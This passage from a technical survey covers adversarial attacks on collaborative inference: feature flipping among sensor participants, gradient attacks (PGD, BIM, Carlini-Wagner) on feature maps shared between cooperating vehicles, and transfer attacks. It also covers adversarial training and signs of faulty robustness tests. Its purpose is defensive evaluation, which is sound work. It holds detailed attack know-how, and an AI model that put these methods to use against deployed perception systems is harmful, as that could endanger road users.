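The ExtraSensory experiment uses one person's data. The researchers trained on the first 1,721 samples and tested on the remaining 465. Each of the ten participants condenses its measurements into 32 features, so the fusion centre receives 320 numbers. In the main series of tests, the last three participants flip their features with amplifications of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20. By the equal-share rule, three attackers in ten should start to change predictions at an amplification between 1 and 3. A second series keeps the amplification at 10 and varies the number of attackers.

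NUS-WIDE is larger, with 60,000 training samples and 10,000 for the untargeted tests. The five labels are buildings, grass, animal, water and person. Two of the four participants hold the image data, split into 360 and 274 values, and the other two hold 500 text values each. Every participant sends 60 features. A single attacker needs an amplification above 3 if all four participants contribute equally and only two labels compete.

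The score in both cases is robust accuracy, the share of predictions that are right while the attack is running.

### Results without a defence

Without an attack, the undefended ExtraSensory system was 83.5 percent (±0.7) accurate. *Supplemental Material for CoPur* reports that accuracy fell to 69.6 percent (±8.8) when the tenth participant, which supplies only the time of day, flipped its features with an amplification of 10. That is about 65 more errors in 465 cases.

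If all ten participants contributed equally and the classifier were linear, an amplification of 10 would have reversed every prediction and left an accuracy of 16.5 percent. The actual damage was much smaller. The time of day probably supplies less than a tenth of the score in most cases, and a neural network doesn't simply add up contributions as the linear model does. The formula explains why the attack works, but the size of the damage has to be measured.

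On NUS-WIDE, the fourth participant flipped its features with the same amplification, and the undefended system scored 68.4 percent (±17.5). The supplement gives clean accuracy only for ExtraSensory, so it doesn't show how much the attack lowered accuracy on NUS-WIDE. The best defended system scored 82.1 percent under the same attack, which suggests that clean accuracy above 80 percent is possible on this dataset.

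Liu and colleagues don't compare the ExtraSensory result with the accuracy of a fixed answer. Answering "sitting" every time would be just as accurate if the person was sitting in 70 percent of the test cases. The data also come from a single person, and samples taken close together probably resemble one another, so 465 of them provide less evidence than 465 independent cases would. The time of day might have much less influence for someone with an irregular daily routine.

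### Silence, alone and combined with flipping

A participant that sends nothing needs even less knowledge than one that flips its features. The supplement tests silence on ExtraSensory both alone and together with the flipped time of day. These are the accuracies of the undefended system, in percent:

| Silent participants | Nobody flips | Time of day flips, amplification 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 ± 0.7 | 69.6 ± 8.8 |
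| Audio | 84.2 ± 1.0 | 68.6 ± 9.7 |
| Audio and phone state | 83.2 ± 0.8 | 68.1 ± 8.3 |
| Audio and phone accelerometer | 78.9 ± 3.1 | 60.1 ± 6.2 |

Losing the audio features makes no measurable difference, even when the phone state is lost too. Losing the accelerometer together with the audio lowers the score by 4.6 points, which is plausible because movement is a better indicator of sitting than battery level is. Anyone claiming that a system tolerates two silent participants therefore has to specify which two. None of the tests silences the time of day, so they don't show how much of the 13.9 points of damage it causes comes from lost information and how much from false information. A tester should always run the silence test on the same participant that flips.

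In the linear model, silence makes flipping easier. A silent participant no longer supports the correct answer, so the attackers' share of the remaining score rises. With ten equal participants, one of which flips, the necessary amplification drops from 9 to 7 when two others are silent. The last row of the table fits this. Flipping alone causes a drop of 13.9 points and silence alone 4.6, while the combined attack causes a drop of 23.4, more than their sum of 18.5. But the extra 5 points are smaller than the spreads of 6 to 9 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that the combination does more harm than the two attacks added together.

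On NUS-WIDE, accuracy fell from 68.4 to 61.7 percent (±15.6) when the first participant, which holds more than half of the image data, also sent nothing. No corresponding test measured the effect of this silence alone.

### Why the results vary so much

Flipping with a fixed amplification always produces the same prediction for a given trained model and test case, so the spreads must come from differences between the trained models. These differences most likely arise because training starts from random weights.

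The contrast between 0.7 and 8.8 points on ExtraSensory is therefore the most useful result in the table. Models from different training runs can be almost equally accurate on clean data but differ widely in accuracy under attack. Developers who choose among them by clean accuracy would not notice this difference.

The spread on NUS-WIDE is too large to be sampling error, which is about half a point for 10,000 test cases. Adding the 17.5-point spread to the 68.4 percent average gives 85.9 percent, more than the best defended system achieved under the same attack. This suggests a lopsided distribution, in which most of the undefended models probably did fairly well and a few failed badly. For example, three models at 79, 78 and 48 percent would average 68.3 with a standard deviation of 17.6.

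In that example, two of the three models would pass a test that the third clearly fails. The result of a flipping test therefore applies only to the trained weights that were tested. Testers should use the weights that will run in the product, repeat the test after every retraining, and report each model's result along with the average.

### Training for participants that drop out

*Robust Collaborative Inference with Vertically Split Data Over Dynamic Device Environments* (Ganguli, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) presents MAGS, a method for training a system to cope with devices that stop communicating because a battery runs out or a storm breaks a connection. "Vertically split" means that each device holds a different part of the same observation, as the phone sensors do. MAGS has three components.

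During training, the researchers drop devices or messages at random and replace the missing features with zeros, so the network learns to predict from incomplete input before deployment.

They also let several devices act as receivers, each making its own prediction from the messages that reach it. If each device independently fails 30 percent of the time, a system with one receiver is down 30 percent of the time. With four receivers, all of them are down at once about 0.8 percent of the time (0.3⁴).

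Finally, the receivers exchange predictions with their neighbours and average them over several rounds, a process the researchers call gossip. This reduces the differences between receivers that got different messages and combines their predictions much as a vote would.

Ganguli and colleagues cut images into 16 patches, gave one patch to each simulated device and broke half of the communication links at random. On StarCraftMNIST, a dataset made from recordings of a strategy game, an ordinary system with one server had an accuracy of 25.8 percent. Training with random dropouts raised this to 42.4 percent, and the full method reached 78.6 percent when counting only devices that could still deliver an answer. If the user picks any device at random, including those that can't be reached, the full method's accuracy is 44.3 percent.

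The redundancy requires many more messages. With 30 percent of the links broken, the one-server system scored 43.0 percent and used about 11 messages per prediction. A version with 16 receivers and four rounds of gossip, trained without dropouts, scored 73.2 percent and used about 836 messages. With four receivers and two rounds, the score was 68.7 percent with 126 messages.

MAGS assumes that devices are unreliable but honest. Random failures rarely remove exactly the participants that matter most, but a dishonest participant may well be one of them. Extra receivers don't help against flipped features either, because the attacker can send the same false features to all of them. Gossip also gives the attacker another message to falsify.

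Training with gaps might still make a system depend less on any one participant, which would raise the amplification an attacker needs, but the closest evidence is discouraging. Liu and colleagues tested a defence that trains on random groups of four sensors, with zeros for the rest, and takes a majority vote over many such groups. When the time-of-day features were flipped, the defence scored 69.7 percent (±12.0), practically the same as no defence. A system needs separate tests for missing numbers and for large false ones.

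### When the test misleads

A system that fails this test has a serious weakness, because the attacker knows so little. Passing is much weaker evidence of robustness, since a system sometimes passes only because of how the receiver handles numbers and would fail against a slightly different attack.

The simplest case is clipping, in which the receiver limits every feature to a fixed range, such as −3 to 3. A feature of 1, flipped with an amplification of 10, then arrives as −3 instead of −10, and a feature of 3 also arrives as −3. For features of size 1 or more, the effective amplification is at most 3, far below the 9 that a single attacker among ten agents needs. A white-box attacker can instead set each feature to whichever end of the range does more damage.

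If the receiver normalises each participant's features to a length of 1, it gets the same numbers whether the attacker chose an amplification of 1 or 20. A tester who sees no change across the range of amplifications should check for this step before calling the system robust.

A range check may reject the enlarged message, which has the same effect as the attacker sending nothing. The check is then what stops the attack, but it only works against large amplifications. The tester should find the largest amplification that still passes and report the result at that level. If the check allows features of twice the normal size, the attackers need more than a third of the score, which a few important sensors might well have.

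Some features can't be negative. Many encoders end with a ReLU, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. No honest participant would then send a negative feature, so the receiver could detect the attack by looking at the signs. If the receiver applies a ReLU of its own before doing anything else, the flipped features simply become zeros. A tester can get around this by flipping the features around their average:

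$$m_i' = \bar{m}_i - A\,(m_i - \bar{m}_i)$$

Here $\bar{m}_i$ is the average of the participant's own past features, so the attacker still knows only its own features. If a feature averages 2 and is now 2.5, an amplification of 3 turns it into 0.5, which looks ordinary. Larger deviations may still produce negative numbers, which the tester can set to zero.

The fusion step can also hide a weakness. Suppose the receiver keeps the largest value that any participant sends for each feature, and three participants would send 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4. If the second one flips the sign of its value and amplifies it by 10, it sends −9 and the receiver keeps 0.4, as it would if that participant had sent nothing. If the second participant amplified its value without flipping the sign, the receiver would keep 9. The system would therefore score well on the test even though the attacker could overwrite the feature.

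Attention has a similar effect. In a simple form of attention, the receiver weights each participant's features by their similarity to its own, which it measures by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Flipping the signs of the attacker's features makes a positive similarity negative, and amplifying them makes it strongly negative, so the receiver gives them almost no weight.

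Two control runs reveal most of these problems. In one, the participant enlarges its features without flipping them. In the other, it adds random noise with the same norm as the flipping perturbation, $-(1+A)\,m_i$, so at an amplification of 10 the noise has 11 times the norm of the true features. If either control does more damage than flipping, a blind attacker can do more damage than the flipping result shows.

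### Later studies that used the attack

Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Inference*, applied the attack to a system in which every participant has a complete classifier of its own. Each one sends a probability for every class, and the receiver combines the lists. Their main tests use 17 participants, of which four are dishonest, and an amplification of 2. For a receiver that takes the plain average, they report these accuracies in percent:

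| Dataset | Flipping | Vote for the runner-up | White-box gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images, 10 classes) | 65.4 | 59.8 | 24.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (images, 100 classes) | 78.8 | 72.8 | 39.2 |
| AG-News (news texts) | 84.5 | 81.4 | 54.9 |

Flipping is the weakest of the three attacks on every dataset. By the equal-share rule, four attackers in 17 need an amplification above 3.25, so an amplification of 2 is low. The requirement that each participant's probabilities add up to 1 also limits the attack.

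Another reason applies when a system has more than two classes. Flipping moves the attacker's support to the class it considers least likely, which is rarely the class closest to winning. Suppose all 17 participants would honestly send (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). One way to flip this list and still send valid probabilities is to reverse the signs of the logits, the raw scores from which the classifier computes the probabilities. With an amplification of 2, the attackers' list becomes about (0.02, 0.10, 0.88). The average over all participants is then (0.46, 0.25, 0.28), and the first class still wins. If the four attackers instead give the second class a probability of 1, the average is (0.459, 0.465, 0.076), and the prediction changes to the second class.

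Dhasade and colleagues test a version of this runner-up attack that uses the true label so that the attacker never votes for the right class. An attacker that always votes for its own second choice would cast the same vote whenever its first choice is right, and it would need no label. This label-free version is a natural second blind test for any system whose participants send class scores.

In the same study, the effect of flipping depended heavily on the form of the data. When participants sent raw logits, which have no upper limit, flipping reduced the accuracy of a system with *CoPur*'s purification defence to close to random guessing on CIFAR-10. Raising either the amplification from 1 to 16 or the number of attackers from one to four was enough to do this.

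Cho, Han and colleagues (2024), in *RIP*, used feature flipping as the untargeted attack when testing their defence for vertical federated learning, where several organisations hold different information about the same people or objects and train a joint model without pooling their data. They tested it on three image datasets and two financial ones, with one attacker among four participants or several among eight. They report that, with one attacker, the defence raised robust accuracy by an average factor of 18 over no defence. That average appears to combine targeted and untargeted attacks, so it is weak evidence about flipping in particular. A few near-total failures of undefended models may also dominate it, since accuracy can rise 18-fold only from below 6 percent.

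Vertical federated learning also needs a wider threat model. Liu and colleagues point out that its participants are outside parties, which would probably attack during training as well as afterwards. A test that flips features only at prediction time does not cover attacks during training.

None of these studies uses vehicle data, and a search for papers on the attack found no test on vehicle feature maps. The search wasn't specifically for vehicle studies, so it may have missed a test of the same idea under another name.

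If the linear model is right, objects hidden from the other vehicles should disappear first. Suppose the receiver averages the maps of five vehicles. If all five see an object equally well, one attacker must amplify its flipped map by more than 4 times to reverse the evidence for the object. If only the attacker and two others see it, and the remaining two maps contribute nothing, an amplification above 2 is enough. If only the attacker sees it, any flipping reverses the evidence. A tester can check this on recorded scenes by counting missed objects according to how many honest vehicles could see them, and by running the same scenes with the attacker sending nothing.

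## Testing with an attacker that knows the whole model

Feature flipping applies the same rule in every scene, so its effect depends partly on luck. An attacker with the whole model can calculate how each number in its message affects the ego vehicle's detections. In the standard worst-case test for vehicles, this attacker adds a perturbation δ of limited size to its own feature map $m_a$ and searches for the δ that increases the ego vehicle's detection loss the most:

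$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\Big(H\big(A(m_1, \ldots, m_a + \delta, \ldots, m_N)\big),\ y\Big)$$

$A$ is again the fusion step and $H$ is the output stage. In *GLST*, $y$ is the true boxes. Tu et al. and *All Vehicles Can Lie* instead use the boxes that the ego vehicle would report without the attack, so the attacker needs no labels. Because these boxes include the detector's existing mistakes, the search also pushes the output away from those mistakes and may correct some of them.

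### PGD, BIM and Carlini-Wagner

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual search method. Despite the name, each step here moves up the loss:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big)$$

The attacker runs its current message through the fusion step and the output stage, computes the loss, and backpropagates to get the gradient with respect to δ. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every entry of δ with a non-zero gradient moves by the step size α. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then brings δ back inside the limit, by clipping each entry separately under an $\ell_\infty$ limit or shrinking the whole perturbation under an $\ell_2$ limit.

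If a message has two numbers, the $\ell_\infty$ limit is 0.1, the step size is 0.04 and the gradient is (0.5, −2), the first step gives the perturbation δ = (0.04, −0.04). If the signs of the gradient stay the same, the second step gives (0.08, −0.08), and the third would give (0.12, −0.12), which the projection cuts to (0.1, −0.1). If the first component of the gradient then turns negative because the prediction has changed, the fourth step lowers the first number in δ to 0.06, a correction that a single large step would miss, and leaves the second at its limit.

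The basic iterative method (BIM) uses the same update as PGD. In *GLST*, the only difference is that PGD starts from a random perturbation within the limit and BIM starts from zero. Starting from zero can keep BIM from moving at all. For example, if the loss is the squared distance from the unattacked prediction, its gradient is zero at that point.

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published the third attack in 2017. Their method looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, instead of the most harmful one within a limit:

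$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(\delta)$$

For an untargeted attack on a classifier, $f$ is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, or zero once another class scores higher. The constant $c$ weights causing an error against keeping the perturbation small, and the attacker tries several values. Because $f$ measures the gap directly, the search doesn't waste steps on changes that increase the loss but leave the prediction correct.

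A detector has no single correct output, so testers must adapt the Carlini-Wagner attack. *All Vehicles Can Lie* lists the same settings for all three of its attacks: a step size of 0.1, 15 iterations and a "stealth metric" of 0.3, which is presumably the limit on perturbation size. Its Carlini-Wagner attack was therefore probably bounded. Without a limit, the attack's results would not be comparable with those of the other two.

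### Why testers grant access to the model

An attacker who takes over one vehicle usually gets the shared model with it. Tu and colleagues and *All Vehicles Can Lie* both define the system as one in which vehicles share a model. Developers already have their own model, so they can easily give a test attacker access to it. Testing this way means they don't have to rely on the model staying secret.

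Knowing the whole model doesn't give an attacker access to the other vehicles' messages, but the gradient depends on them. *GLST* says that its attacker can't see the honest collaborators' features, yet its objective includes those features in the fusion step. A test report should therefore list which messages the attack code read.

### One dishonest vehicle among two, four or six

Tu and colleagues introduced this test for shared features in 2021. They let the attacker change each feature value by at most 0.1 and counted a detection as correct if its IoU was above 0.7. Random noise within the same limit had no effect on detection.

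In a simulated drone set-up, two to seven cameras photograph four to eight objects. With two cameras, one of them controlled by the attacker, average precision (AP) fell from 0.663 to 0.004 after 15 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). With six cameras, AP under attack was still only 0.138.

The vehicle data start from real LiDAR recordings, which a simulator converts into the views of other cars in the same scene. V2VNet's graph neural network proved harder to attack than a plain mean, as these AP scores without and with one attacker show:

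| Fusion step | 2 vehicles | 4 vehicles | 6 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.821 → 0.009 | 0.893 → 0.129 | 0.924 → 0.418 |
| Graph network, mean | 0.822 → 0.076 | 0.899 → 0.523 | 0.929 → 0.762 |
| Graph network, median | 0.821 → 0.128 | 0.871 → 0.677 | 0.908 → 0.863 |
| Graph network, soft median | 0.822 → 0.215 | 0.897 → 0.614 | 0.925 → 0.850 |

Each additional honest vehicle weakens the attack by lowering the attacker's weight in the mean. A median resists the attack better because one extreme value can't move it past the honest values in the middle. But it also discards information, which lowers clean AP by about two points with six vehicles.

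The damage depends on the number of vehicles as well as the share that are attackers. When half of the vehicles are dishonest and plan their perturbations together, AP is 0.076 with two vehicles, 0.283 with four and 0.351 with six. Attackers also do more damage when they coordinate. Three attackers among six vehicles leave an AP of 0.351 if they optimise jointly, but 0.516 if each assumes that all the other messages are honest. *GLST* tests independent attackers, so its results may understate the damage a coordinated group could do.

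The loss function also affects the outcome. With two vehicles, maximising the detector's training loss left an AP of 0.208, compared with 0.076 for the loss Tu and colleagues designed. They trace the difference to non-maximum suppression, which keeps only the most confident of the overlapping boxes. An attacker who wants an object to disappear should therefore focus on lowering that box's confidence. The usual training loss, $-\log p$, has a slope of size 2 at a confidence of 0.5 and only 1.1 at 0.9, while the slope of their replacement, $-\log(1-p)$, rises from 2 to 10. Their loss also rewards badly placed boxes and false ones.

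The attacker took only one gradient step per frame, so these vehicle results are not a true worst case. To compensate, it started from the previous frame's perturbation, shifted to account for its own movement. When Tu and colleagues made the attacker start afresh in every frame, again with one step, AP was 0.570, 0.802 and 0.871 for two, four and six vehicles. Both tests used the same model, the same budget and the same attacker knowledge of the model, so the label "white-box" alone is a poor guide to how strong a test was.

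### Training on attacked messages

Adversarial training adds a newly computed perturbation to each training example and teaches the network to give the right answer anyway. If θ stands for the network's weights, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\delta, y; \theta)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. With four vehicles and attackers that plan together, Tu and colleagues measured these AP scores:

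| Attackers during training | No attacker in the test | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.899 | 0.523 | 0.283 | 0.121 |
| 1 | 0.901 | 0.900 | 0.820 | 0.753 |
| 2 | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.889 | 0.883 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.895 | 0.889 | 0.885 |

Training against one attacker removes nearly all the damage that one attacker does, without lowering performance on clean data. Training against three lowers clean performance by less than half a point. A model trained against only one attacker still loses about 15 points when three attack, so training has to include as many attackers as the threat model allows.

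However, the test uses the same kind of attack as the training. The vehicle attack takes one step per frame, and networks trained against one-step attacks can learn to make that step ineffective while staying vulnerable to several smaller ones. Before relying on such a model, a tester should attack it with many steps, several random starts, a different loss and a budget above 0.1. *All Vehicles Can Lie* criticises adversarial training in general for needing a lot of computation and generalising poorly.

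### Three attacks on five fusion methods

Recent figures for undefended systems come from *All Vehicles Can Lie*, which appeared at the 2026 CVPR computer-vision conference. Two of five vehicles are dishonest and optimise their perturbations jointly. The data are five scenes of 100 frames from V2X-Sim. These are the AP scores at an IoU threshold of 0.5:

| Run | Mean | Maximum | Sum | V2VNet | DiscoNet |
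|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.796 | 0.786 | 0.779 | 0.807 | 0.805 |
| PGD | 0.165 | 0.272 | 0.137 | 0.170 | 0.210 |
| BIM | 0.137 | 0.335 | 0.046 | 0.135 | 0.210 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.075 | 0.260 | 0.085 | 0.107 | 0.149 |
| Ego vehicle alone | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0.564 |

Every attacked system does much worse than the ego vehicle would alone. With V2VNet, collaboration raises AP by 0.24 when every vehicle is honest, but a PGD attack lowers the collaborative AP by 0.64. If every attack did this much damage, collaboration would do worse on average than the ego vehicle alone once more than about 38 percent of frames were attacked. The single-vehicle AP of 0.564 comes from an honest ego vehicle, which the paper's threat model doesn't guarantee.

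No single attack is the strongest against every fusion method. Carlini-Wagner does the most damage to four of them, but BIM does more damage to sum fusion. Testing with PGD alone would overstate the robustness of sum fusion, which has an AP of 0.137 under PGD but only 0.046 under BIM.

The damage from PGD and BIM differs by 9 points on the sum and 6 points on the maximum, which is suspicious. If only their starting points differ, as in *GLST*, two thorough searches should do similar damage. At least one search in each pair stopped well short of the most damaging perturbation, and the true worst case may be lower than any figure in the table.

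These figures are hard to compare with older ones. Tu and colleagues also attacked V2VNet with two dishonest vehicles out of five and found an AP of 0.413 at the 0.7 threshold. *All Vehicles Can Lie* reports 0.145 for PGD at that threshold, but its limit on each change appears to be three times as large, its attackers take 15 steps instead of one, and the datasets are different. The two results don't show how much each difference contributes to the gap.

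### The depth of the cut and the size of the message

A designer of intermediate fusion has to choose how many layers run before transmission and how many numbers to send. Research on split computing, in which a phone runs the first layers of a network and a server runs the rest, provides evidence on both choices. In *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing*, Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2023) let an attacker alter the features on their way to the server. They used 1,000 labelled photographs from the standard ImageNet collection that the networks classified correctly without an attack.

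They cut two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet152, at different depths. Both have five blocks of layers. The table gives the percentage of images for which PGD caused an error, at two limits on the change to any one number:

| Attacked data | VGG16, limit 0.003 | VGG16, limit 0.015 | ResNet152, limit 0.003 | ResNet152, limit 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 98.8 | 99.9 | 88.1 | 99.4 |
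| Features after block 1 | 50.3 | 98.5 | 65.5 | 99.1 |
| Features after block 3 | 22.3 | 93.5 | 43.1 | 98.5 |
| Features after block 5 | 6.5 | 35.2 | 1.6 | 7.3 |

Cutting the model later makes the attack harder, but at the larger limit only the last cut helps much. That cut also leaves most of the computation to the phone, which split computing is meant to avoid.

Message size affects attack success less regularly. Zhang, Abdi and colleagues added a narrow layer to ResNet152 that compresses the features before transmission. With 12 channels, accuracy on clean images fell only from 78.3 to 77.5 percent, and attacks succeeded less often than on the original network. With 3 channels, accuracy fell to 70.0 percent and most attacks became more successful again, but the success rate of one fell from 79.5 to 75.0 percent. The researchers attribute this drop to variation between runs, although they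 put that variation at only 2 to 3 percent.

Their explanation uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells about another. Write $I(Y;T)$ for what the features $T$ tell about the correct label $Y$. Their formula for features under attack is

$$I(Y; T_{adv}) = I^*(Y;T) - O\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal{T}|\,|\mathcal{Y}|}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

The first term on the right is the information that an ideal network would keep. The second is a penalty that grows with the number of values the features and labels can take, $|\mathcal{T}|$ and $|\mathcal{Y}|$, and shrinks with the number of training examples, $n$. Compression reduces the penalty but, if taken too far, also reduces the first term. This fits the results for 12 and 3 channels. The argument is weak as a proof, because the penalty comes from a bound on the error in estimating mutual information from a limited sample. The paper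 assumes that an attacker pushes the network to that bound, and doesn't derive this from the limit on δ.

The comparison between depths also has a problem, because the limit is the same absolute number at every layer. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, but features have no fixed range. A change of 0.003 is tiny if a layer's features are around 10 and large if they are around 0.01, so part of the apparent protection may come from the scale of the features. A relative limit, like the one Wang and colleagues use for vehicles with different encoders, would be fairer.

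A late cut also helps only if the size of the attacker's changes is limited. Late fusion cuts at the latest possible point, after the boxes are finished, and an attacker without a size limit can rewrite the boxes. Vehicle designers therefore can't conclude from the split-computing results that sending later features is safer in general.

### What the test can prove

If a perturbation within the stated budget lowers AP to 0.17, then AP under the worst attack within that budget is at most 0.17. A stronger search may find a perturbation that lowers it further. A high AP under attack is weaker evidence, because the system may be robust or the search may have missed a more damaging perturbation.

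A successful attack also doesn't prove that a car could carry it out on the road. Wang and colleagues timed their strongest gradient search, which takes 500 steps, on the kind of embedded computer that vehicles use. It needed 2.3 to 28.6 seconds per frame, depending on the fusion model, but vehicles exchange features about every 100 milliseconds. The search also used each frame's true labels. A single step took 6 to 81 milliseconds, which fits into the interval but leaves little time for the rest of the processing. An attacker without the model has to compute the perturbation on a substitute, and such perturbations did far less damage in Tu and colleagues' tests.

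### Signs of a faulty test

A tester can detect many weak searches by varying the number of steps and the budget. Wang and colleagues report enough of these runs to show how the results of effective and weak searches differ. Their attacker tries only to make objects disappear, and the table gives the AP that remains at ε = 1.0. In V2VAM all vehicles use the same encoder, while the other three systems translate between different encoders.

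| System | No attack | Random noise | 1 step | 50 steps | 500 steps, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VAM | 0.957 | 0.946 | 0.417 | 0.081 | 0.030 |
| HEAL | 0.866 | 0.744 | 0.374 | 0.373 | 0.277 |
| UniTrans | 0.882 | 0.866 | 0.263 | 0.288 | 0.062 |
| CodeFilling | 0.876 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.803 | 0.800 |

As expected, noise does little damage to V2VAM, and each increase in attack effort does more. Going from 1 to 50 steps makes the attack no stronger on HEAL and slightly weaker on UniTrans, so a test that stopped at 50 steps would have overestimated the robustness of both systems. The adaptive search does better because it adjusts its steps to the size of the gradients and tries four random starting points.

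A larger budget should also increase the damage. CodeFilling replaces each feature with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, so a small change to a feature usually has no effect and the gradient is a poor guide for the attacker. Gradient attacks left an AP of at least 0.78, even with budgets up to five times as large. This is typical of gradient masking, in which harmful changes are still possible but the gradient does not indicate their direction. Rounding and other forms of compression can have the same effect, which is why Zhang, Abdi and colleagues left gradient attacks out of their comparison of compression methods.

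Testers commonly get around such a step by computing the gradient as if the step left its input unchanged. For a random step, they average the gradient over several draws. Neither method was enough on CodeFilling, but a neural network trained in advance to produce perturbations lowered AP to 0.709, and to 0.646 with a budget 1.5 times as large. Wang and colleagues also tried an attack that could change the codes without any limit. It lowered AP to 0.686, which they treat as roughly the most damage that changing the codes can do. But 0.686 isn't the limit if their trained network reached 0.646, unless the two runs differed in some other way.

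If random noise within the same budget does more damage than the attack, the step size is the first thing to check. The standard attack on HEAL and STAMP had this problem because it used one step size for the whole map, although the budget varied by feature. Suppose nine features in ten are 0 and the tenth is 2. At ε = 1.0, the relative budget allows a change of 0.2 to each zero and 2 to the active feature, an average of 0.38. The standard rule sets the step at 2.5 times the average budget divided by the number of steps, so the active feature can move by at most 2.5 × 0.38 = 0.95 in total, less than half of its budget. Scaling each step to the feature's own budget fixes this.

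Another warning sign is a gradient of zero almost everywhere. On HEAL, STAMP and CodeFilling, less than 1 percent of the numbers in the attacker's message had a non-zero gradient, because the loss covered only the map cells responsible for real objects. Gradient steps that started from zero never changed the other numbers, and neighbouring cells still detected the same objects. On HEAL and STAMP, the search reached a better attack loss than the trained network but left a higher AP. When a better loss comes with a higher AP, the tester needs a different loss or a starting point that also disturbs the neighbouring cells. With such a start, the same 500-step search lowered AP on HEAL from 0.271 to 0.209.

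A white-box attack should do at least as much damage as a blind one within the same budget. If flipping the features, with the change scaled down to fit the budget, does more damage than PGD, the PGD search is faulty, and the tester can restart it from the scaled-down flip.

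## Testing with an attacker that has partial knowledge

Many attackers know more than a blind attacker but less than a white-box attacker. They may have their own encoder, overhear messages on the radio channel, or train a similar model. Most use a transfer attack, which computes a perturbation on a substitute model and sends it to the real receiver. An attacker could in principle query the receiver and adjust the perturbation based on its outputs. But Tu and colleagues note that such methods need thousands of queries even on the tiny images in CIFAR-10, and an attacker has no chance to make that many against a moving car.

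An attacker without any model can do little with its own features if the size of the change is limited. Wang and colleagues tested a bounded form of feature flipping, pushing every number in the attacker's feature map towards the opposite sign by as much as the limit ε allowed. At ε = 1.0, AP fell only from 0.866 to 0.861 on HEAL and from 0.899 to 0.883 on STAMP. Random noise within the same limit lowered AP to 0.744 on HEAL and 0.716 on STAMP. Most numbers in these maps are zero (79 percent on HEAL, 91 percent on STAMP) and so have no sign to reverse. The test doesn't cover large amplifications, which would exceed the limit.

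### Why transfer is harder on features than on images

Pixel values have the same meaning for different image classifiers, and a change that misleads one classifier often misleads another. Shared features have no such common meaning across models, because training rewards correct detections without directly constraining the feature values.

Suppose the victim's encoder describes each place on the map with two numbers, the first for "car" and the second for "road surface". A substitute has learned the same two numbers in the opposite order. A parked car gives (3, 0.5) in the victim's features and (0.5, 3) in the substitute's. To hide the car from the substitute, the attacker lowers the second number by 1. The same change turns the victim's features into (3, −0.5), which leaves the number for "car" at 3.

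A different random seed alone can cause a swap like this. Tu and colleagues list different starting weights and non-deterministic GPU operations as further causes. They found ordinary transfer attacks almost completely ineffective.

### Learning from intercepted messages

An attacker that overhears the victim fleet's messages can train its own encoder to produce similar ones. Tu and colleagues assume that the attacker collects these messages but not the sensor scans behind them, so it can't train the encoder on matched pairs of scans and messages. It can only make the overall distribution of its messages resemble that of the intercepted ones.

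For this, Tu and colleagues use a method called adversarial discriminative domain adaptation. The attacker trains three networks together: a substitute encoder $F'$, a substitute $G'$ for everything after transmission, and a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that a message came from the real fleet. With $m$ for an intercepted message and $x$ for one of the attacker's own scans, the training problem is

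$$\min_{F',\,G'}\ \max_{D}\ \ L_{\text{task}}(x) + \beta\big[\log D(m) + \log\big(1 - D(F'(x))\big)\big]$$

The first term trains the substitute to detect objects. The second, weighted by β, trains $D$ to distinguish real messages from imitations and $F'$ to produce imitations that $D$ cannot distinguish. When the imitations are good, $D$ performs no better than chance. The attacker then runs a gradient search on $G'$ and adds the result to its real message.

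In Tu and colleagues' experiments, the attack transferred much more effectively once this step had given the two sets of features similar distributions. The attack is designed to cause missed, false and badly placed boxes.

Two sets of features can have the same distribution without having the same meanings. If "car" and "road surface" had the same spread of values and were otherwise interchangeable, the discriminator couldn't detect a swap. In practice, cars are rare and road is common, so their values are distributed differently and the discriminator can separate them. Features with similar statistics remain ambiguous, which is one plausible reason the transferred perturbations did far less damage than white-box ones.

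An attacker that holds part of a split model has an easier start. In the phone-and-watch case, each participant runs the real encoder for its sensor, so its features have the meaning the rest of the model expects. An attacker that lacks the output stage but can collect labelled examples can train a small classifier on its own features as a substitute, and learn roughly which directions in feature space favour which answers.

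The linear model from the feature-flipping tests shows how much an attacker could gain from knowing the receiver's weights. If the attacker's features are (2, −1) and the receiver's weights for them are (0.1, −1), their contribution is 1.2. Flipping the features with an amplification of 1 changes the contribution by −2.4 and needs a perturbation of norm 4.47. A perturbation of the same norm aimed against the weights changes it by −4.5, nearly twice as much. The attacker still can't tell how large a change it needs, because that depends on what the honest participants send.

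### Several substitutes for one unseen victim

A perturbation that works on several substitute models is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) build an attack on this idea in *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*. Their attacker sees the features, positions and timestamps that the vehicles exchange. It doesn't know the architecture or weights of the victim's model, can't compute gradients through that model, and never sees its predictions.

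SOMBRA, published in 2025, is closer to a white-box attack. As Lin and colleagues describe it, SOMBRA computes perturbations with full access to a source model and then applies them to other models. It is designed to make models miss objects, and it exploits the attention weights of the fusion step. Lin and colleagues also started from a white-box attack, Pretend Benign, which mainly alters places that the ego vehicle can't check with its own sensors. Its perturbations transferred poorly between models, particularly those with different backbones, the networks that turn a scan into features.

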